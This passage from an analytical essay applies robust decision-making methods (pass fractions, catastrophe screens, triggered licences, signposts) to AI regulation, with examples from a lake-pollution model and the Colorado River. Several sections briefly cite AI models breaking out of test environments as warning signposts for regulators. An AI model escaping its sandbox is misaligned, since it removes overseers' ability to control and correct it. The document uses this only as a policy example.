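Mogensen and Thorstad raise a more general problem, which they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. A person who is unsure which probability is correct, but gives each candidate a weight, has in effect chosen the weighted average. The domain criterion therefore relies on a single probability assignment, which it was supposed to avoid. For example, Starr's equal weights give harm before release an average probability of 25% with four scenarios and 50% with two.

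They suspect the same of robustness scores. To say that a package succeeds in "more" futures than another, an analyst needs a way to measure the size of a set of futures, and counting them looks very much like assuming that they are equally likely. In their classic 1972 paper on robustness in planning, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta admitted that their own measure gives the same answer as the Laplace rule, which treats all futures as equally likely, if every acceptable outcome is worth 1 and every other outcome 0. The pass fraction has the same form. This is awkward for researchers who turned to robustness because they distrusted single sets of probabilities.

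Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply for analysts who count probability distributions instead of futures. A weight is a probability only if exactly one of the things weighted is the true one. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is thin, the right response is a set of distributions, none of which is uniquely correct. On that view, giving more weight to some of the distributions doesn't mean that the true one is more likely to be among them, because there is no true one.

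In a talk on his paper with Thorstad, Mogensen said the two of them were "interested if not wholly persuaded" by this approach. One worry is that weighting the distributions may be attractive only because people secretly treat one distribution as correct. Another is that RDM's own developers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist.

The reply is much weaker when analysts count futures, as they usually do in RDM. Exactly one future will happen, so if the weights on the possible futures add up to 1, they behave like probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge of covertly using probabilities harder to answer here.

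An analyst could answer that the sample is only for exploring. Sriver and colleagues write that theirs "makes no statement about the relative likelihood" of different cases. This is a fair reason to run the 500 cases and search them for patterns, but it does not justify ranking packages by pass fraction, because anyone who picks the package with the highest share is using the count to choose.

### Futures as voters

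Mogensen and Thorstad also make a more sympathetic case for counting by comparing it with an election. Each probability distribution is a voter, and each policy is a candidate. Starr's rule is plurality voting, in which each voter picks one favourite. Robust satisficing, the rule of choosing the option that does well enough most often, is approval voting, in which each voter picks every candidate they find acceptable.

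Approval voting handles similar options better than plurality voting does. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone. The combination wins under plurality voting. If somebody splits it into two versions, one with a larger subsidy, each version may get 30% and the tax alone wins. Under approval voting, most people who like one version will approve of both, so splitting does little harm. This matters in policy analysis because anyone can divide a licensing package into dozens of slightly different ones.

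The advantage depends on a fixed threshold. If "acceptable" means low regret, adding a new package can make an old one unacceptable even though the old one's results haven't changed. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject regret as the test of a satisfactory result, although RDM's developers often use it. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect that left the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. They are right about what "catastrophe" means, but an unavoidable catastrophe shouldn't affect the parties' choice between packages.

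The comparison with voting fails when severity matters, because an approval vote does not record how bad the rejected outcome is. If each of the 1,000 futures counts as a vote for every package that works in it, staged release beats licensing by 940 to 500. Licensing fails in 500 futures, and in 440 of those it loses 14 or 30 points. Staged release fails in 60 futures and loses 400 points in each.

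The good reasons for ignoring the strength of people's preferences in elections don't apply to futures. Voters are separate people with equal claims, nobody can easily compare how strongly they feel, and many would exaggerate if it helped their side. Futures have no claims to equal treatment, the analyst has already measured the losses on one scale, and, as Mogensen and Thorstad themselves remark, futures cannot act strategically.

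An analyst could therefore use score voting, in which every voter rates every candidate and the best total wins. If the ratings are losses, licensing wins because it has the lowest mean loss. Score voting also resists vote-splitting, since adding a new package doesn't change the ratings of the old ones. Both score voting and the pass fraction rely on weighting the futures equally. The argument about vote-splitting therefore favours approval voting over plurality voting, but not over score voting. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that other voting methods may be better than approval voting and regard this as the main obstacle to their defence.

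Their version improves on the pass fraction in one respect. Its voters are probability distributions, and each vote depends on the expected loss, so the size of the losses counts. If the parties accept an expected loss of up to 20, staged release wins approval only from voters that put the probability of harm before release below 3.6%, while licensing wins approval from all those that put it below 25%. The threshold is still a problem, however, because changing it can reverse the ranking. If the parties accept an expected loss of no more than 10, staged release still wins approval from voters that put the probability below 1.1%, but licensing wins none.

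### Rules that give disasters more weight

If counting passes is inadequate, the parties need another rule. Each of the main candidates has a serious drawback.

**Expected value** accounts for both the likelihood and the size of a loss, and a disaster that happens under every package does not affect the choice. Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, credit it with simple and intuitive foundations. Its drawback is that people may disagree about the probabilities. The break-even calculation helps only when everyone's guesses fall on the same side of the break-even point.

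**The average loss in the worst tenth of futures** appeals to people who want protection against the worst outcomes. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) similarly defines robustness as giving up a little expected performance for a large improvement in the worst cases. But ranking by this average alone does not limit how much expected performance is given up. A package that lost 35 points in every future would beat licensing, which loses an average of 36 in its worst tenth, even though the package's mean loss would be more than twice that of licensing. The score also depends on which futures are sampled. Adding 1,000 harmless futures would cut the score of staged release from 243 to 126.

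**Minimax regret** also ignores futures in which all the packages fail equally. But its ranking depends on which packages are compared, and it takes no account of probability, so a one-in-a-million future can determine the ranking as easily as a likely one.

**Maximin** is defensible when the worst outcome is irreversible, no gain elsewhere could make up for it, and nobody can usefully estimate its probability. Otherwise it is too crude. Mogensen and Thorstad object that rules of this type give extreme views too much power. A policy that does far better than its rival in moderate conditions can lose because it does slightly worse in the most extreme ones.

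With **a catastrophe screen**, the parties first reject every package that leads to catastrophe too often, then rank the rest by pass fraction or mean loss. If they keep the threshold for catastrophe at 100 points and accept catastrophic losses in at most 1% of futures, only licensing remains. The screen prevents small reductions in loss across hundreds of ordinary futures from outweighing a catastrophe in a few.

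The tolerance is hard to set. If it is zero, a single future can rule out a package, as under maximin. If it is above zero, the parties need to know how likely the catastrophe is, a question they hoped to avoid. The screen may also reject every package, so it should count only futures in which at least one package would have prevented the catastrophe.

In the example, all five rules favour licensing if the parties take the counts of futures at face value. If the parties instead think that harm before release has only a 1% chance, expected value favours staged release, while maximin and minimax regret still favour licensing. At that probability, licensing loses 3.9 points more on average but removes a 1% chance of losing an extra 360. A government should at least see this trade-off before it decides, and it might well accept it if the extra loss included deaths or irreversible damage.

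The most sensible procedure is probably to compare the packages' expected losses using a break-even calculation, and to add a screen only for irreversible harm, with a published tolerance. The parties can still report the pass fraction to describe how often each package meets its goals.

### Putting disaster first

Some strategists would go further and make avoiding disaster the main aim. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take this view in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They fear an all-out race between states that each expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

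They want the United States to prioritise avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however the technology develops, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. Their strategy does not aim to win that race or to slow it down. Drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they recommend making the AI industry and its supporting systems more resilient and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

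This resembles a catastrophe screen combined with the lake study's third robust approach, which is to keep options open. It suits deep uncertainty because a country can prepare for a shock without predicting when AGI will arrive. But a government can't rely on "avoid disaster first" when a measure lowers the risk of one disaster and raises the risk of another. Weapons that deter an attack, for example, might also alarm a rival into attacking sooner. The government would have to compare how likely and how bad the two disasters are, which is an expected-value question again.

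Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), recommends resilience for a different reason. It describes AI competition as a marathon to accumulate net benefits, meaning the gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A government that puts avoiding disaster first and one that wants the largest net gain could both pay for backup systems and emergency plans. They would disagree about a measure that prevents a very unlikely disaster at a high everyday cost.

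### When one extreme future decides

When a ranking rule gives more weight to disasters, the people who describe those disasters have more influence over the result. Sriver and colleagues note that planners have little guidance on how to choose a worst case. Planners become overconfident if they choose one that is too mild and waste money if it is too harsh. Even in climate science, the highest projections of sea-level rise by 2100 have varied greatly between assessments.

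Suppose an opponent of licensing proposes a future in which hackers break into the licensing office and steal the designs of every advanced model. Licensing would lose 10,000 points, while the other packages would do as well as they usually do when harm comes after release. The analyst replaces one of the 500 futures in that scenario with this one.

| Measure | Staged release | Compute reporting | Licensing before the change | Licensing after it |
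|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss (maximin) | 400 | 200 | 40 | 10,000 |
| Largest regret | 360 | 160 | 22 | 9,994 |
| Average loss in the worst tenth | 243 | 144 | 36 | 136 |
| Mean loss | 29.3 | 25.5 | 14.8 | 24.8 |

One future in 1,000 moves licensing from first place to last under maximin and minimax regret. Licensing stays first on the other two measures, but only narrowly on mean loss. If the opponent had claimed a loss of 11,000, licensing would have fallen behind compute reporting on mean loss too. So averaging reduces the influence of an extreme future, but a large enough loss can still change the ranking.

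The parties shouldn't ignore all such futures, since the disaster they most need to prevent may seem barely plausible at first. Before a proposed disaster enters the ensemble, they can ask for three things. Its sponsor should explain step by step how it would happen, so that the analyst can put it into the equations. The analyst should search equally hard for disasters under every package, because a search aimed only at licensing will make licensing look the most dangerous. And the parties should see the break-even probability. Here, licensing has the lowest expected loss unless the chance of the theft is more than about 1 in 900.

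Few people can tell a chance of 1 in 900 from 1 in 9,000, so the break-even method isn't much help with probabilities this small. The parties may find it easier to secure the office's files than to agree on how likely the theft is.

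## Revising the package for the futures that matter most

The three packages in the example are first drafts, and the parties should try to fix their weaknesses before choosing one. For example, a government that learns its licensing office could be hacked can secure the office's files, and one that learns staged release fails when harm comes before release can change how staged release works.

### Three ways to repair staged release

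Staged release loses 400 points in 60 of the 1,000 futures because it puts no limits on what a developer does with a model before outsiders get it. A government could add such limits by requiring a developer to get a licence before its own staff or software agents use a new model.

The simplest repair is to combine the two measures permanently. That way, nobody has to notice a danger in time, but developers face paperwork and delay in every future, even those where AI progresses slowly.

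Another way to revise the package is to hedge, which means paying a little now to reduce the damage if things go wrong. For example, a government could fund backup systems for hospitals and banks.

The government could also start with staged release, prepare the internal licence, and bring the licence into force only when a signpost appears. A signpost is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that a dangerous scenario is arriving. One signpost might be a model breaking out of its test environment.

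The table compares these packages, again with fictional losses. In ordinary futures, the triggered licence has a loss one point higher than plain staged release, because somebody has to watch for the sign.

| Package | Slow progress | Harm after release | Training below the compute threshold | Harm before release | Mean loss | Pass fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | 4 | 6 | 8 | 400 | 29.3 | 94% |
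| Licensing | 14 | 8 | 30 | 40 | 14.8 | 50% |
| Staged release, permanent internal licence | 11 | 10 | 12 | 45 | 12.7 | 50% |
| Staged release, triggered licence, warning always works | 5 | 7 | 9 | 50 | 9.3 | 94% |
| Staged release, triggered licence, warning always missed | 5 | 7 | 9 | 400 | 30.3 | 94% |

The triggered licence has the lowest mean loss if the warning works. Its pass fraction is 94% whether or not the warning works, the same as that of unrepaired staged release. An analyst who looked only at pass fractions would see no benefit from the repair.

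### How often the warning can fail

Let *m* be the share of the harm-before-release futures in which officials miss the warning or get it too late. The average loss in that scenario is then 50 + 350*m*, and the mean loss over all futures is

9.3 + 21*m*.

This is below licensing's 14.8 only if *m* is less than about 26%, and it beats the permanent internal licence only if *m* is less than about 16%.

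These limits assume that the 6% share of harm before release is correct. The next table shows how the limit against plain licensing changes with the probability of that scenario, if the other three scenarios stay in the same proportion to one another.

| Probability of harm before release | Highest miss rate at which the triggered licence beats licensing |
|---|---|
| 2% | 89% |
| 6% | 26% |
| 10% | 14% |
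| 20% | 5% |
| 40% | None |

The more likely the danger, the more reliable the warning has to be. If the danger is 40% likely, licensing is better even if the warning never fails, because it loses 40 points in the disaster instead of 50.

A hedge reduces the harm done by an unreliable warning. Suppose the backup systems lower the package's score by one point in every future and cut the loss in a missed disaster from 400 points to 200. The package would then beat licensing even if officials missed the warning half the time. The hedge is worth adding if they miss it more than about 8% of the time.

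Suppose each false alarm also adds 10 points to the loss, because developers stop work while officials investigate. A strict trigger that misses 30% of disasters and gives a false alarm in 2% of the other futures has a mean loss of 15.7, which is worse than licensing. A sensitive trigger that misses 10% and gives a false alarm in 20% has a mean loss of 13.2. With these numbers, lowering the miss rate by one percentage point is worth raising the false-alarm rate by two.

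### Adaptive planning

The handbook edited by Marchau and colleagues describes a procedure for writing plans of this kind, called dynamic adaptive planning. It has five steps:

1. **Set the stage.** The planners define success, list the constraints and collect the available measures.
2. **Assemble a first plan.** They also write down what has to be true for it to succeed. For staged release, one such condition is that dangers appear only after release.
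3. **Protect the plan now.** They mitigate problems that are almost certain, hedge against uncertain ones, and try to make the bad conditions themselves less likely, which the handbook calls *shaping*. They look for opportunities as well as dangers.
4. **Set up monitoring.** For each remaining weakness, they choose a signpost and a *trigger*, the level at which the policy changes.
5. **Prepare the responses.** They draft the orders, train the staff and find the money before anyone needs them. If events undermine the plan's basic assumptions, they reassess the whole plan.

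The handbook illustrates the steps with a simplified example, not a real plan, for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The airline KLM, which accounted for more than half of the flights, might move much of its business to Paris. The airport could hedge by attracting other airlines and preparing to change its terminal, and it could make the move less likely by maintaining good relations with KLM. It could also design a new runway now but build it only if conditions required it.

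In a related method, policy pathways, planners also estimate how long each measure will keep working. They first look for the measure's *tipping point*, the condition at which it stops meeting their goals, and then use scenarios to estimate when that condition might occur.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and developers must report runs above 10²⁵. Reporting reaches its tipping point when the computation needed falls below 10²⁵. That takes about 2.1 years if the computation needed falls by two-thirds a year, and 3.3 years if it halves every year. If adopting a lower threshold takes a year, officials must start work within 1.1 years at the faster rate or 2.3 years at the slower one. They can meet either deadline without knowing the rate by starting when the computation needed falls to 3 × 10²⁵, which leaves a year even at the faster rate.

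The full method has seven steps:

1. Describe the system, the goals and the uncertainties.
2. Find the conditions in which present policy fails.
3. Do the same for each alternative measure and drop the ineffective ones.
4. Link the remaining measures into sequences, or pathways, and compare their costs and the options each one closes off.
5. Choose what to do now, which options to keep open and which signposts to watch.
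6. Carry out the first actions.
7. Monitor the signposts and change course when one reaches its trigger.

Planners usually draw the pathways like a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, and the stations show where a government can switch to another measure.

A good signpost gives enough time to act and rarely misses a danger or raises a false alarm. The outcome a policy officially aims to prevent is often a poor signpost. Flood planners may aim to prevent extreme floods, for example, but these are too rare to reveal a trend. Similarly, a government should not wait for an AI incident that kills 50 people before it requires a licence. Smaller breakouts during tests would be a more useful signpost because they are likely to happen earlier and more often.

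### The Colorado River

Seven American states share the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. In 2010, the states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation began the Colorado River Basin Study to find out whether the river could meet demand over the next 50 years. RAND researchers joined the team. RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) reported that the study found shortages in many plausible futures.

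According to Marchau and colleagues' handbook, the analysts combined thousands of possible river flows with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 futures. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, more than 1,000 feet above sea level. Scenario discovery showed this goal was in danger when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its driest eight years averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot would cover an acre of land to a depth of one foot.)

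The team assembled four portfolios from up to 40 measures, such as saving water on farms, reusing wastewater and desalination, and listed the most cost-effective first. Each year, a simulated manager checked three signposts: the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell, and the river's flow over the previous five years. When these fell below their triggers, the manager started the next project on the list.

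In futures with a declining water supply, the two portfolios that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A third, with more environmentally friendly measures, cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

In 2015, while working on a follow-up to the study, Evan Bloom tried several trigger levels with the largest portfolio. The table shows four of the results.

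| Strategy | Futures in which the goals are missed |
|---|---|
| Current management | 54% |
| The study's own triggers | 48% |
| Much earlier triggers | 19% |
| Carry out every measure regardless | 11% |

Adding the study's triggers to current management cut failures by only six percentage points. Moving the triggers earlier cut failures by another 29 percentage points. Carrying out every measure regardless prevented the most failures but spent money on unnecessary projects in wet futures.

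Bloom also simulated how a planner would learn from observing the river. In 2012, the planner assigned a 50% probability to a declining supply, 25% to a severely declining one and 25% to neither. In a future where the decline was severe, the planner had ruled out "neither" by 2040 but still wasn't certain that the decline was severe. If a severe decline was about 30% likely, none of the portfolios was likely to be enough. The states would then need larger changes, such as water pricing and markets.

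The Colorado River basin went ahead with some of the measures that looked sensible in most futures, but the river still ran short. *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (Myskow, 2026) described the worst water year on record and deadlocked talks among the states. On 21 August 2026 the federal government issued its own operating rules for 2027 and 2028, within a ten-year framework. The U.S. Department of the Interior (2026) reported in *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* that the two big reservoirs together held less water than at any time since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. *Feds impose Colorado River cuts as reservoirs hit record lows* (von Kaenel, 2026) reported that the federal cuts fall first on the downstream states and could lead to a legal fight between states.

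The study had warned of shortages, so this doesn't discredit it. A reservoir's level is about as good as a signpost can be, since it is public, easy to measure and hard to fake. Yet the states could all see it falling and still spent years arguing over who should give up water. The simulated manager never had to get seven states to agree. An AI package therefore has to settle who will act, and who will bear the losses, before the signpost appears.

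### Letting a computer search for packages

A person thought of the triggered licence, but a computer can also propose packages, using a search like the genetic algorithm that Barnett and colleagues applied to AI policy. Scoring every candidate package in thousands of futures would take too long, so researchers score candidates in only a few futures during the search, then test the packages it finds in many more.

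Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, compared three such searches on the familiar problem of a town that pollutes a lake. The town wants economic benefits, low peak pollution, few abrupt policy changes and a lake that stays below its tipping point.

- **One-future search** looks for the best plans in a single reference future.
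- **Five-future search** repeats this in four more futures, chosen because the first plans did badly in them.
- **Robust search** scores every candidate by its pass fractions in 50 futures.

The researchers then tested all the plans in the same 10,000 futures. The table shows the results for a fixed schedule of pollution and for a rule that sets each year's pollution based on the state of the lake. A plan counts as "among the best" if no other plan has a pass fraction at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one.

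| Search | Evaluations, fixed schedule | Evaluations, yearly rule | Among the best, fixed schedule | Among the best, yearly rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One future | 500,000 | 100,000 | 1 of 90 | 6 of 110 |
| Five futures | 2.5 million | 500,000 | 25 of 291 | 58 of 209 |
| Robust | 15 million | 5 million | 7 of 7 | 22 of 22 |

Every plan from the robust search stayed among the best, but the search took six to ten times as much computation as the five-future search. Its plans also tended to do worse in any single future. Bartholomew and Kwakkel recommend the five-future search in most cases.

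Their results only partly support their other conclusion, that adaptive plans are more robust. They tested a third kind of plan, a rule that the town could revise only every ten years. Plans from the one-future search had an overall robustness score across the four goals of 0.044 with the fixed schedule, 0.153 with the yearly rule and 0.010 with the ten-year rule. With the five-future search, the ten-year rule scored 0.142, more than twice as much as the fixed schedule. A rule that changes slowly can apparently be worse than one that never changes, unless its designers prepare it for bad conditions. This matters for legislators because they seldom revise laws quickly.

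Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, studied how to choose a few futures in which to search for plans. They ran five random plans for the lake through 500 futures, which gave 2,500 results. They kept the 206 results that were in the worse half on all four goals, then compared about 72 million sets of four to find the most varied. Searching in those four futures produced a wider choice of plans than searching in the reference future, and many were more robust on every goal except peak pollution.

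But four futures picked at random worked nearly as well. When the researchers tested the plans from both searches in 1,000 futures, only one plan from each search was in the better half on all four goals by their main measure of robustness. Eker and Kwakkel suspect that this result is particular to the lake. AI packages could easily be different, because their disasters are concentrated in a small group of futures. Four random futures from the example would include a case of harm before release only 22% of the time, and an internal licence would show no benefit in a search without such a case.

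A computer search that maximised the pass fraction would rank plain staged release and the triggered licence equally, since both score 94%. It would be better to minimise the mean loss and reject packages that lead to catastrophe too often. The search can also adjust only the measures it has been given, such as the length of a hold or the level of a trigger, so someone has to think of an internal licence before the search can include it.

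### Could signposts work for AI?

Much of the best evidence about a dangerous AI model is on the developer's computers. Anthropic chose to disclose its models' break-ins during tests in 2026, but another developer might keep such incidents secret.

A company's own halt procedure may be one source of warning. Suppose a developer can stop a model's output within a minute of a halt order and reviews every model before its staff may use it.

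The minute begins only when somebody gives the order, and noticing the problem and deciding to act may take much longer. A model could also break out during research, before the review, so the internal licence in the example should cover research runs too, at least once the trigger has been reached. A government learns nothing from a company's own halt procedure unless the company has to report each halt.

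Outside evaluators could provide that information if they worked inside the company with the same access as its employees. They would also need the right to report what they found without the company's approval. Otherwise, the company could withhold the findings that should trigger the licence.

Evaluators like these could reveal a secret sign, but only at the companies that admit them. If they detect 90% of the dangers at those companies, and a quarter of all dangers arise elsewhere, they would miss about a third of the total, which is above the 26% limit. A government that wants to rely on evaluators should probably require every leading developer to admit them, and should receive their findings directly.

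Developers can also game a signpost. If a breakout during testing triggers a licensing requirement, a company has a reason to test less or to call the breakout a software fault. Using several signposts helps only if they don't miss the same disasters. Two independent signposts that each miss 40% of disasters would both miss only 16%. If both depend on the same company's records, they could still miss nearly 40%.

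A warning can also come too late. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled every three months. If dangerous abilities grew as fast, a government that needed ten months to check a warning and set up a licensing office would have to put the trigger at about a tenth of the dangerous level, and many harmless models would reach it. If the office already existed and could act within three months, the trigger could be at half the dangerous level. Preparing the response in advance therefore reduces false alarms as well as delay.

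Laws that allow for change seldom specify what should trigger it. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, examined four prominent frameworks, including the EU AI Act. None of them specifies what information would trigger a change. The Act is hard to amend, but the European Commission can change some parts, including the compute threshold, without a new law.

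Kolt and colleagues don't consider this a serious defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency will miss some. They want officials to have discretion and to use it early, for example by tightening safety standards on interim test results. Harm that spreads through connected systems can multiply while officials wait, whereas the cost of extra safeguards usually grows steadily.

The argument for letting officials act early is persuasive, but discretion also lets them do nothing, and the dispute over the Colorado River shows how long people can put off an unpopular decision. A reasonable compromise is to have a few named signs trigger the licence automatically for a limited period, perhaps 90 days, and let officials extend it, end it early or act on unlisted signs.

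### How a repair can fail

The most basic mistake is to write a trigger that nobody has the authority to act on. The executive order of June 2026 authorises no mandatory licensing, so a triggered licence in the United States would need a clear legal basis before the sign appeared. Authority can also be withdrawn, as when President Trump in January 2025 revoked the October 2023 executive order that placed reporting duties on developers. If the same happened to the triggered licence, the government would pay for the monitoring and get no protection, and the mean loss would be 30.3, slightly worse than with plain staged release.

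Some steps cannot be reversed. If the last stage of a release is to publish a model's weights, a warning a month later is useless for that model. The government could delay irreversible steps the longest and require stronger evidence for them. The same caution applies to restrictions, because a company that closes during a long halt may not reopen when officials discover that the alarm was false.

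Analysts can also make the mistake of testing a repair only on the futures they used to design it. Suppose they adjust the trigger until it catches 57 of the 60 original disasters. The miss rate is 5% and the mean loss is 10.3, well below the loss under licensing. In 1,000 newly drawn futures, however, the same trigger misses 20 of 60 disasters. The mean loss rises to 16.3, which is worse than under licensing.

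Bartholomew and Kwakkel had a similar result. With the ten-year rule, their robust search produced plans that did well on economic benefit in the final test but protected the lake poorly. They think the 50 futures used in the search led it to favour plans that took more risks with the lake. They also warn that a plan designed for one set of bad futures may be vulnerable in quite different ones. For instance, an internal licence might lead developers to move their research abroad, where officials would see no warnings. The analyst should therefore test the revised package in new futures and repeat the search for its weaknesses from the beginning.
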